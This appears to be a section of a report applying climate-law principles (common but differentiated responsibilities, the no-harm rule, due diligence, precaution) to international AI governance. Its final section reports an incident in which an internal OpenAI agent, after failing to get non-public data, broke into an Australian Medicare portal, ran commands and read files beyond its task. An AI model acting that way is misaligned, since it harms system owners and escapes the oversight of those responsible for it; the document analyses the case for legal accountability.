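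CBDR has therefore worked as a rule about who should do more from now on, and vulnerable countries have had to seek compensation by other routes. Countries that build AI would probably insist on the same limit in an AI treaty. The United States refused liability for its past emissions, so it is unlikely to accept liability for a possible AI catastrophe.

### Kyoto's lists

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle by setting binding numerical targets for a list of developed countries and none for developing countries. Together, the targets would have cut the listed countries' emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012.

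Rajamani explains that the countries on the list had identified themselves as developed, without any set criteria, and that the list roughly matched the membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Some borderline cases were treated oddly, with Ukraine given a target while Qatar and Singapore had none.

China had no target under the Kyoto Protocol either. Around 2006 it overtook the United States as the largest annual emitter, and by 2012 it was emitting well over twice as much as in 1997. A country could be moved to the list of those with targets only if it agreed, and a fast-growing economy had little reason to agree. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a deal that set targets only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

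Exempting China from emissions targets was reasonable in 1992, when it was poor and emitted little per person. The mistake was failing to decide when the exemption would end. A rule that gave a country a target once its income or emissions per person passed a fixed level would have applied to China automatically, although China might not have signed a treaty that included it.

A fixed list would go out of date even faster for AI. Kyoto took just over seven years to come into force after governments adopted it, which is longer than the time between OpenAI's founding and its release of ChatGPT.

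### Paris and the self-set pledge

In the years before the Paris Agreement of 2015, developed countries wanted to reword the principle to reflect current economic realities, and developing countries refused. The 2011 decision that launched the talks left CBDR out because governments could not agree on how to phrase it. The principle returned in 2014, soon after a joint statement by the United States and China, with the added words "in the light of different national circumstances". The addition let both sides sign while disagreeing about what it meant. China and India argued that it changed nothing important, because capabilities had always evolved, while the United States argued that it allowed countries to move between categories.

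The Paris Agreement still refers to developed and developing countries but doesn't list them. Each country sets its own pledge to cut emissions and explains why it considers the pledge fair and ambitious. Galvao Ferreira, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, notes that no mechanism exists to review whether an individual country's pledge is adequate or fair. Every five years governments review only their collective progress, so they may conclude that the total falls short but not which countries did too little.

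Negotiators have mentioned many criteria for deciding a country's fair share. Galvao Ferreira lists past or current emissions, measured in total or per person, along with financial, technological and institutional capacity and stage of development. None of the treaties sets out such a list or the weight each criterion should have. Paris fixed Kyoto's worst gap, because China and India now make pledges like everyone else, but it did so by giving up any agreed division of duties.

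### The Court counts past emissions, but doesn't say how much

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate duties. It held that CBDR takes account of states' "historical and current contributions" to cumulative emissions, as well as their current capabilities and national circumstances. Rajamani thinks this settles the old dispute in favour of counting both contributions and capabilities, even though the treaties contain little evidence that governments had agreed to count past emissions. Rajamani was counsel for Vanuatu in the case and might be expected to welcome the result, but also openly acknowledges its limits.

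The Court described CBDR as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a source of new obligations. In discussing due diligence, the standard of care that states owe under customary law, it named a state's capabilities as a key factor and did not discuss its past emissions. It also did not treat vulnerability as a basis for dividing duties. Three judges thought the Court gave CBDR too little effect. Judge Yusuf accused the Court of drawing a "formalistic veil" over the differences between states' contributions, Judge Sebutinde thought the principle should have led to additional obligations for developed countries, and Judge Xue said the Court had given it only a "nominal effect". Judges Bhandari and Cleveland put more weight on capabilities and warned that CBDR is no "get-out-of-jail card".

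On the frozen lists, the Court held that a state's status as developed or developing can change. It described a spectrum from developed states to the least developed. Between them it placed states that have grown considerably since 1992, some of which are now large emitters. Judge Xue counted about 110 states in this middle group and objected that no criteria define it. Rajamani replies that no criteria define the other groups either, which is true but doesn't help much, because each state still decides where it belongs on the spectrum under the Paris Agreement.

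Verfassungsblog's *Cooperation Without Justice?* (2025), by Matthias Petel, criticises the opinion for "differentiation without quantification". The Court said that developed countries must do more, but not how much more, and it gave no formula for sharing the remaining carbon budget. Petel contrasts equal allowances for every person with grandfathering, which bases future allowances partly on past emissions. Of the roughly 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide left in the 1.5°C budget, the United States, with 4% of the world's people, would get 6 billion under equal allowances, a little over one year of its present emissions. Grandfathering based entirely on current emissions would give it, like every other country, nearly four years' worth. Petel concedes that the Court's caution may have been wise in the current political climate, but it leaves the worst-affected countries without an answer.

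### What would count as a contribution to AI risk

An AI version of CBDR would need a substitute for cumulative emissions. The table compares four candidates, using figures from Epoch AI for the first three.

| Measure | United States and China | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 72% and 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 | Counts harmless work along with dangerous work |
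| Capability of the best models | Best downloadable model for cybersecurity, a Chinese one, six or seven months behind the best closed models | Gives a ranking, not a quantity that governments can divide |
| Revenue | China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic | Misses free models and secret projects |
| Number of frontier developers | Possibly about level | Depends on who counts as a developer |

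Depending on the measure, the United States bears ten times as much responsibility as China, seven times as much, or about the same amount. Each government would presumably argue for the measure that suited it. Measuring by web traffic would assign the United States an even larger share. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American language models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6%.

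Computing power is the easiest of the four to build rules on, because chips and data centres are physical things that inspectors can count. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes national rules linked to computation, such as risk assessments, advance approval and reports on data centre use, with an international agency to harmonise and monitor them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also points out that countries whose laws use numerical thresholds can agree on a shared one, whereas laws based on verbal descriptions give them nothing definite to align.

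Computing power is an awkward measure of responsibility, though, because a company from one country can use it in another. If an American company trains a model in a rented data centre in the Gulf, the computation could count towards the host country or towards the United States. Climate negotiators face a similar problem with factories that make goods for export, and they usually count the emissions where the factory is. Under the same rule for AI, a country's share of responsibility would fall if its companies rented machines abroad.

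Capability is the measure closest to what people fear. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous however little it cost to train. But test results can't be added up like tonnes of emissions, so it is unclear whether a country with two such models is twice as responsible as a country with one. Revenue is easier to add up and fits the argument that those who benefit should pay. But a company would owe a lot for a popular, harmless writing assistant and nothing for a military system that is never sold. Developers are simple to count, but a merger of two companies would lower their country's count without making anyone safer.

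Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 still warms the planet, but a language model from 2020 does almost no harm today. The lasting effect of past AI work is the knowledge it produced. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and developers everywhere have built on it. A strictly historical measure would hold the United States responsible for that publication, and would encourage companies to keep even their safety research secret.

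Governments could use different measures for different purposes. Capability could determine which models need testing, computing power could help inspectors find the projects that might produce them, and revenue could determine who pays. That would avoid each measure's worst fault, though governments would still have to agree on how to test for capability.

### What governments and campaigners have asked for

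The most explicit official-sounding proposal comes from the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. Its report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, recommends a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism". It names common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) and the special treatment of poorer countries in world trade law as models. Under the mechanism, leading developers would be responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, and affected parties would have a right to supervise them.

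Under the proposal, duties would depend on a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", which are all forms of capacity. The proposal omits past contribution, which the Court had endorsed for climate four months earlier. It also gives no numbers and doesn't explain how an affected country would supervise a company in California or Hangzhou. It is a statement of principle, at about the stage climate law had reached in 1992.

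Lean reports that two networks of civil society groups from developing countries called for CBDR by name in July 2026, just before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The networks have 45 and 26 organisations, according to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The networks want CBDR mainly to secure support for AI infrastructure and models in the South. They separately demand a moratorium on systems that threaten human rights, such as spyware and autonomous weapons.

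Developing countries' governments have been more careful. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva for the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, never mentions CBDR. The group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for training, technology transfer, access to data and voluntary financing, whereas in climate talks it has insisted for decades that rich countries owe it money. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, also treats AI as a development issue in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), and adds that a handful of large economies should not decide the rules alone. The World Internet Conference reports that the BRICS group of emerging economies has also called for inclusive and fair AI governance.

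China prefers the language of equal rights. In November 2025 it submitted its Global AI Governance Initiative to a UN commission. The version published by Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity news site, gives all countries an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It singles out major powers in one place, where it calls for caution in the military use of AI. China is both an AI developer and a member of the developing bloc, so equal rights are convenient for it. Heavier duties for AI developers would apply to China too.

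At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, few of the non-Western governments quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, asked developer countries to take on heavier safety duties:

- Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".
- India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.
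- Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."
- Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.
- Barbados wanted rules that every state had had the opportunity to shape.

Finland and Norway, two rich countries with no frontier AI developer, made the clearest call for control. They proposed testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and 22 leaders supported them at the launch, according to the Norwegian government.

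This is almost the reverse of the climate negotiations, where poorer countries wanted rich ones to cut emissions and rich countries wanted poorer ones to join in. With AI, many poorer countries worry more about being shut out of the technology than about a catastrophe. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes a similar split. The major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks, while India and many countries in the Global South focus on who has access to frontier models. An AI version of CBDR that offered only heavier safety duties for developer countries would leave out most of what its intended supporters are asking for.

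### Splitting $10 billion

Suppose three countries agree to spend $10 billion a year on AI safety, for testing models, training inspectors and preparing hospitals for an engineered epidemic. The first country builds frontier AI. The second is a large economy with many data centres but no frontier developer, and the third is a small island state.

| | Developer country | Large economy | Small island state |
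|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 million | 1.2 billion | 100,000 |
| Income per person | $80,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of AI computing power | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| **Bill by contribution** | $9 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| **Bill by total income** | $8 billion | $2 billion | $333,000 |
| **Bill by population** | $2 billion | $8 billion | $667,000 |

Splitting the cost by population is the easiest option to reject. Everyone would pay $6.67, but that is sixteen times as large a share of income in the large economy as in the developer country. People who did nothing to create the risk would also pay for most of the precautions.

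The developer country would owe a similar amount whether bills were based on contribution or income, as is true of historical emitters. The large economy has more reason to dispute the choice, because its bill doubles if income is the basis. It could also object to being charged for computers that run hospital software and online shops. If only the training of frontier models counted, it would pay nothing and the developer country would pay the full $10 billion, or about $33 per inhabitant.

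Total income is a crude measure of ability to pay. This country of 1.2 billion people earning $5,000 each would get the same $2 billion bill as a country of 120 million people earning $50,000 each. If the first $5,000 of each person's income is exempt, the country of 1.2 billion pays nothing, but the island state still pays about $222,000 because its average income is higher. A small island can be badly exposed without being especially poor, so a formula based on income alone doesn't account for its exposure. The Court's decision not to treat vulnerability as a separate basis for dividing climate duties causes the same problem.

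How countries divide costs may also affect who has power. SCSP, an American think tank, proposes an international AI body funded mostly by governments, in proportion to their votes, and partly by companies, in proportion to their market value. Under that rule, a country that develops AI and pays 90% of the governments' share would get 90% of the votes, while an island that owes nothing would get none. For CBDR to work as its supporters intend, votes have to be separate from payments.

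### Could dangerous work move to countries with lighter duties?

The main objection to an AI version of CBDR is that lighter duties for latecomers could defeat its purpose. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argues that strict rules in the United States would not be enough, because developers in countries with laxer standards could still build systems that endanger the whole world. The World Internet Conference also argues that a regulatory gap in any single country could endanger the rest, which is hard to reconcile with its own call for differentiated duties.

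Climate policy can tolerate exemptions because only total emissions matter. Suppose ten countries emit 10 tonnes each and want to halve their total to 50. If one poor country is exempt and still emits 10, the group can reach 50 if the other nine cut to about 4.4 tonnes each instead of 5.

Suppose ten AI developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year if they are careful, and a 2% chance if they are not. With ten careful developers, the yearly risk is about 1%. If one of them moves to a country with no rules and stops being careful, the risk rises to nearly 3%. The other nine can't make up for this, because even if they all shut down, the risk would still be 2%, twice what it was when everyone was careful.

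Moving is also easier for an AI developer than for a steelworks. It can rent the chips and electricity it needs, and some governments want its business. Jahangir and Hendrix quote President Javier Milei of Argentina promising not to regulate preemptively, and offering tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Nobody has shown that a frontier developer has moved to escape safety rules, and the prospect of losing staff, investors and government contracts may be enough to prevent it. But national rules are already uneven. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, the survey of twenty middle powers, Peru and Switzerland prohibit some practices in general-purpose AI and do nothing else, and the United Arab Emirates has extensive rules on evaluation but none on reporting serious incidents.

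The best reply is to apply the same safety limits everywhere but vary what each country pays and what support it receives. Aviation works roughly like this. An airline from a poor country has to meet the same international standards as Lufthansa, and its government can get help with training inspectors. For AI, every country could require the same tests before a developer releases a model above a certain capability, while developer countries paid for the tests, trained other countries' regulators and gave them access to the results. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a similar combination of a common framework for evaluating frontier models, fairer access and technical support. A chip agreement like the one Belfield proposes could help enforce the limits if members refused to sell advanced chips to countries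 that rejected them.

Not every rule would have to be the same in every country. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* assesses nine policy areas on harm across borders, the scope for firms to shop around for weak rules, differences in governments' capacity and the need for systems to work together. It finds strong benefits from international rules for evaluating models, overseeing providers of computing power and monitoring incidents, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and reducing bias. Kenya and Germany could therefore have different privacy rules without putting anyone else at much risk. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares countries' policies, similarly argues that differences can reflect legitimate national priorities but become a problem when they prevent a shared minimum of protection.

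Uniform limits still favour countries that are already ahead. If a treaty froze capability at today's level, American and Chinese companies would keep their models and an Indian company would have to stop before it caught up, which is the gatekeeping that Pakistan warned about. A fair treaty would have to apply the same limits to existing models and give countries without frontier developers a real part in setting them. Latecomers could also reasonably ask the developer countries to accept limits first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, so developers may find weak rules without leaving the United States.

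## The legal duty not to harm other states

The no-harm rule requires a state to take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states. The rule belongs to customary law and binds states that never agreed to it in writing, so it is harder to avoid than a treaty's heavier duties, which a country can escape by refusing to sign. No treaty deals specifically with AI catastrophe, so a vulnerable country that wanted a legal argument against a developer country would probably start with this rule.

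### From a smelter to a set of steps

In the 1920s and 1930s, a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, gave off sulphur dioxide that drifted down the valley into Washington state and damaged farms and forests. The United States took up the farmers' complaint, and the two countries sent it to a tribunal. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for recent damage. In 1941 it held that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. It also set limits on the smelter's sulphur emissions that varied with the weather.

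Lawyers usually trace the no-harm rule to the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. Canada was held responsible even though a private company ran the smelter, much as the United States might be held responsible for harm caused by OpenAI. The United States brought the claim, so it can't easily deny that the rule exists. But Canada had agreed beforehand to accept the tribunal's decision, and no country developing AI has done that for harm caused by AI.

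In 1949 the International Court of Justice applied a similar idea to mines rather than pollution. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and the Court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of experts that drafts rules for states, later turned these cases into a procedure. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, describes how slowly this went. Pemmaraju led the work from 1997 to 2006, but the Commission had started in 1978, with the question of who should pay when a lawful activity causes harm abroad. Its members could not agree, and in 1992 they decided to deal with prevention first. They finished the articles on prevention in 2001. If a company wanted to build a paper mill just upstream of a border, the articles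 would require roughly this:

1. The company needs the government's permission before it builds the mill or makes a major change to it.
2. Before deciding, the government has someone assess the harm the mill might do across the border.
3. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government notifies the country downstream and waits up to six months for a reply.
4. The two governments consult on precautions, weighing the danger against the mill's benefits and the cost of making it safer.
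5. The government keeps emergency plans ready, and warns its neighbour without delay if something goes wrong.

The downstream country has no veto. If talks fail, the upstream government can still approve the mill, as long as it takes its neighbour's interests into account.

The Commission's definition of risk suits AI well because it includes a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so a government can't ignore a danger just because it is unlikely. The rules on notice suit AI less well, because they assume that the government knows which states are in danger. A frontier model might endanger every state, and developers often release new models less than six months apart, which is the time the rules allow for a reply. States would need a common body to receive the notices and reply on their behalf.

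The articles also cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences, which would include an engineered epidemic but might not include a stolen database. They are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them, though courts use them as evidence of what the law is.

### When a careful state still causes harm

Suppose the upstream government followed every step and inspected the mill each month, but an unexpected earthquake cracked a waste tank and the leak killed the fish downstream. The government has not breached its duty, because the no-harm rule requires due diligence, which means doing what can reasonably be expected, not guaranteeing a result. If the government had never inspected the mill, it would be in breach and would owe reparation for the damage that followed.

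States would need a rule of strict liability, which is liability without fault, to make the careful government pay as well. A few treaties contain one. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, however careful the launch was.

The Commission tried and failed to write a general rule of this kind. According to Pemmaraju, Julio Barbosa, who led the work from 1985 to 1996, first proposed strict liability for states. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful. Barbosa then proposed that a state should be liable only for its own carelessness, while the company running the activity should pay whether or not it was at fault.

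Developing countries had a different worry, which came from the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. The plant was in India, but Union Carbide, an American company, controlled and managed it. Host countries feared that they would have to answer for dangers that a foreign company understood much better than they did. A Gulf state that rents a data centre to an American AI developer is in a similar position, because it may not know what the developer is training there.

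Little had changed by July 2025, when the Court issued its *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The Court held that "polluter pays" was not part of the law it had to apply, because the climate treaties don't contain it and states have not accepted that it binds them directly without a treaty. It left open the possibility that rules of strict liability for hazardous activities are developing. So the most popular moral argument in climate justice has little legal force between states. If the United States supervised its AI companies properly and one of them caused a catastrophe anyway, customary law would give other countries no clear right to compensation.

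### What two courts required of emitters

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave its opinion on climate change in May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states. It held that greenhouse gas emissions are pollution of the sea, so states that have joined the UN convention on the law of the sea must work to prevent them. The United States has never joined, but a year later the International Court of Justice found that the duty also exists in customary law, which applies to states outside the convention too.

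The Court rejected some governments' argument that the no-harm rule covers only direct harm across a border, like the fumes from Trail, and not a global process with many causes. It noted that in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons it had already recognised a duty to respect the environment beyond any state's territory.

That reasoning helps with AI, which also threatens the whole world rather than one neighbour. But the Court was speaking about harm to the environment, and most of the harm feared from AI would be to people, computers and institutions. The Corfu Channel case did not concern the environment, and the Commission's articles protect people and property too, so extending the duty to AI would be reasonable. No international court has yet done so, and the United States would probably resist. In a 2021 statement to the UN on cyberspace, it wrote that it had not found enough state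 practice to show that due diligence is a general legal obligation.

Both courts called the standard of care "stringent". A state must regulate the dangerous activity by law, enforce that law, and monitor the results. It must also assess risks, take account of science and international standards, and warn and consult other states where appropriate. The standard is higher for states with more money and expertise. The Court added that the required care rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm.

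AI could cause harm as serious as human extinction, but the probability is disputed. The Court called the standard for climate stringent partly because the UN's climate science panel had "indisputably established" the risk, and no one has established the risk of extinction from AI that firmly. A developer country could also argue that it was doing as much as other governments, since there are few international AI standards to measure it against. That defence may not last, because the Court held that even non-binding standards can help to define due diligence. Governments that sign a voluntary declaration on testing frontier models may therefore be raising the legal standard they have to meet.

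#### Private companies

Governments do not emit most greenhouse gases themselves, and several argued that they could not be responsible for what private companies do. The Court answered that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies. It listed fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences among the actions that may put a state in breach. For AI, the equivalents might be granting a data centre tax breaks without safety conditions, or having no rules on testing.

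This part of the opinion applies to AI almost unchanged, because a claim against a state for failing to regulate doesn't depend on finding the person who made the decision. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues that AI weakens the link between a human decision and its outcome. Designers, operators and data may be in different countries, and even the developer may not know why a system did what it did. Where international law requires a claimant to identify who acted, the claimant may find nobody. In a claim for failure to regulate, the claimant instead has to show what a reasonable government would have required of the company, and that this government did not require it.

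Sayapin wants due diligence to become a continuous duty to find and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, with compulsory assessments before powerful systems go into use. The Court already asks states whose companies emit greenhouse gases to do something close to this, so the proposal is less of a departure from existing law than it sounds.

#### Many contributors

Emitters also argued that no one can connect a particular flood to a particular country. Some other governments wanted the Court to presume the connection. The Court rejected both positions. A state can be in breach even if its conduct has caused no damage. Causation matters only when another state claims reparation, and then the claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss.

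For climate damage, establishing causation involves asking whether climate change caused the event and how much of the damage is due to a particular state. Science can often settle the first question, while the second depends on the evidence in each case. An injured state may bring a claim against one emitter without suing all the others.

AI has far fewer contributors, which should make causation easier to prove. If a system escaped its developer's control, investigators might know within days whose it was. But most of the evidence would be on the developer's own servers, and a criminal who used a downloaded model to design a virus might leave no record. The Corfu Channel case offers some help. The Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where the proof would have been.

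The separation of breach from damage matters even more for AI, because a state can break the law before any catastrophe happens. The wrong is creating the risk, as when someone points a revolver at a sleeping neighbour. The Commission's early drafts, by contrast, gave other states no right of action when a government merely failed to take precautions, and Barbosa would have allowed a claim only after harm had occurred.

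#### Who can complain, and what they can ask for

The Court held that states owe their climate duties to all other states, because everyone has an interest in shared resources like the atmosphere. Any state can therefore demand that a breach stop, but only an injured state can claim reparation for itself. If the same were true of AI, Tuvalu could complain about American AI regulation without having lost anything. The argument is harder to make for AI because AI does not pollute a shared resource, though an AI disaster that spread by itself would concern every state just as much.

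A state in breach must first stop the breach, which the Court calls cessation. This may involve repealing the laws or permits that caused the problem. For AI, it would probably mean introducing proper supervision rather than closing the companies. The state may also have to promise not to repeat the breach. If the breach caused damage, the state owes reparation, which can mean rebuilding what it damaged, paying money or apologising. The Court acknowledged that compensation for climate damage may be difficult to calculate, and it did not name any state that owed it.

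### What the opinions cannot compel

An advisory opinion explains what the law is, so a government that ignores it may well be breaking the law, but the opinion itself is not binding. To get a binding order, a state would have to sue, and the Court can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Even if the Court issues a binding judgment, the losing state may not comply. The United States refused to do so when the Court ruled against it in 1986 for supporting rebels in Nicaragua.

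Vanuatu, which had led the campaign for the climate opinion, took it back to the UN General Assembly in 2026. On 20 May the Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a resolution supporting the opinion, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026). It asked states to carry out their existing pledges and take all possible steps to avoid significant damage to the climate. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. The Italian weekly Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that the United States had run a pressure campaign to make Vanuatu withdraw the text.

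China voted for the resolution, as the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* notes. The resolution also asks the UN Secretary-General to report on how far states are complying, in time for the session that opens in September 2027. The report can embarrass a government but carries no penalties. China's vote also committed it to fairly little, since the opinion sets no figure for the cuts any country must make.

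The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but it remains bound by the no-harm rule. In the Court's view, a state outside the climate treaties still has its duties under customary law and must show that its policies satisfy them, whereas a state that complies with the treaties can point to its compliance. In practice, no court could require the United States to show this.

National courts may have more effect. Internazionale reports that a court has already cited the opinion in ruling that the Dutch government did too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island. But Bonaire is part of the Netherlands, so the government was failing its own residents. A farmer in Bangladesh would find it much harder to win a similar ruling against the Netherlands.

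An opinion on AI would probably follow a similar course. The General Assembly could request one by majority vote, even if the United States and China objected. The opinion might clarify the duty and give campaigners something to quote in national courts, but it could not make either country test a model.

### Does the law already require states to prevent extinction?

Three law professors in Hong Kong think that governments don't need to wait for a new treaty or opinion. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

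1. AI might wipe out humanity. Experts disagree about the probability, but generally accept that it is above zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against irreversible harm.
3. The principle began in environmental law but has become a general principle of international law, and it now covers any threat to humanity's existence.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
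5. So states must regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The conclusion doesn't depend on extinction being likely. It is also fairly modest, since a duty to regulate lets governments choose among testing, licensing and a complete halt. But some steps in the argument are difficult to establish.

#### Is precaution a general principle of law?

In international law, a "general principle" is a source of law alongside treaties and custom. If precaution is one, it can apply to a new danger even if no state has agreed to that. The Court called precaution a guiding principle that helps to interpret other rules, but did not call it a general principle. It also agreed with a 2011 opinion of the Law of the Sea Tribunal that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

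The wording of the precautionary principle is another obstacle. The version in the Rio Declaration, which the Court quoted, concerns "environmental degradation" and covers only cost-effective measures. A government could accept it in full and still argue that it doesn't apply to AI, or that pausing a trillion-dollar industry isn't cost-effective. The United States has also long preferred the term precautionary "approach", partly to avoid implying that it is bound by a principle.

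Druzin and colleagues may not need to argue for a general principle covering every threat to humanity. If precaution is part of due diligence, the no-harm rule already requires states to act on plausible risks before the science is settled. The rule would still have to cover AI, but that is a smaller step than creating a general principle.

#### Does the right to life reach people abroad?

The main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, obliges each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Court has held for years that this can include people abroad, such as those in territory the state occupies. But a woman in Nairobi who dies in an epidemic designed with an American AI model was never under American control in that sense.

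Courts disagree about whether a state owes human rights duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities it controls. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2017 that it can, if its control over the activity is effective. The European Court of Human Rights refused in 2024 to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. The International Court of Justice left the question open in its climate opinion, because the answer depends on each treaty. The United States denies that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies outside its territory, and China has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

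This problem can be avoided in the case of extinction, because a system that killed everyone would kill Americans too. The United States would have to prevent that even if it owed human rights duties only to its own residents, and regulation strict enough to protect people in Ohio from extinction would also protect people in Nairobi. The woman in Nairobi would still have no claim of her own and would depend on Americans or other governments to insist on the duty. But for a smaller disaster, such as an epidemic, a government could prepare its own hospitals, leave its AI companies unregulated and say that it had protected everyone it owed a duty to. The no-harm rule is the better argument in those cases because it exists to protect other states.

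#### What counts as a foreseeable risk?

A probability of harm above zero can't be enough to trigger a duty to regulate. Before the physics laboratory CERN started its largest particle collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN had physicists examine the danger, and the collider went ahead after they found no plausible way for this to happen. That seems about right, because a remote chance of total disaster can be a good reason to investigate without obliging governments to restrict anything.

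AI passes this test more easily than the collider did. The heads of leading developers have warned of extinction, and Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. These are plausible indications of risk, but they are opinions, which are weaker evidence than the temperature and sea level measurements the Court had. A judge could accept that the danger is foreseeable and still decide that a government acted reasonably by testing models instead of banning them.

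The duty to investigate risks is probably the most secure. The Court held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, within their means. A country that develops frontier models and has the world's best laboratories can't refuse to test those models and then argue in its defense that their dangers are unknown.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government computer system. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own, such as searching websites and running code. This one was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister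 presented to parliament in November.

After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept access.

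| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

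For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least another 29 days to tell Australia, using an address meant for tips from the public. The last nine days of delay occurred within the Australian government.

Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese told the UN General Assembly about an OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal and complained to Sam Altman about the slow disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). He said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). By then, Australia's signals intelligence agency was investigating, and three other government systems may have been affected. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*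 (Coker, 2026) reports that the government confirmed the agent had reached non-public files. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

#### What the duty would have required of the United States

Australia complained mainly to OpenAI. The no-harm rule binds states, so a legal complaint would have to be about what the United States did or failed to do.

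The first difficulty is whether the harm was significant. Under the Commission's articles, significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. Reading some program files and leaving a test file probably falls short of that, and may not count as a physical consequence. Australia would have a stronger argument based on risk, because the duty covers risks as well as harm already done. An agent that can break into a statistics portal without being asked might also break into a hospital's systems.

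Due diligence would then have required some precautions from the United States before June. It could have made developers keep agents without safeguards off the open internet, or at least watch them closely enough to notice a break-in within days. A law that covered only publicly released models would have missed this agent, which OpenAI was using internally. The federal government, however, had been opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. But it defines these mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody would probably not count. The law also does not require anyone to tell a foreign government.

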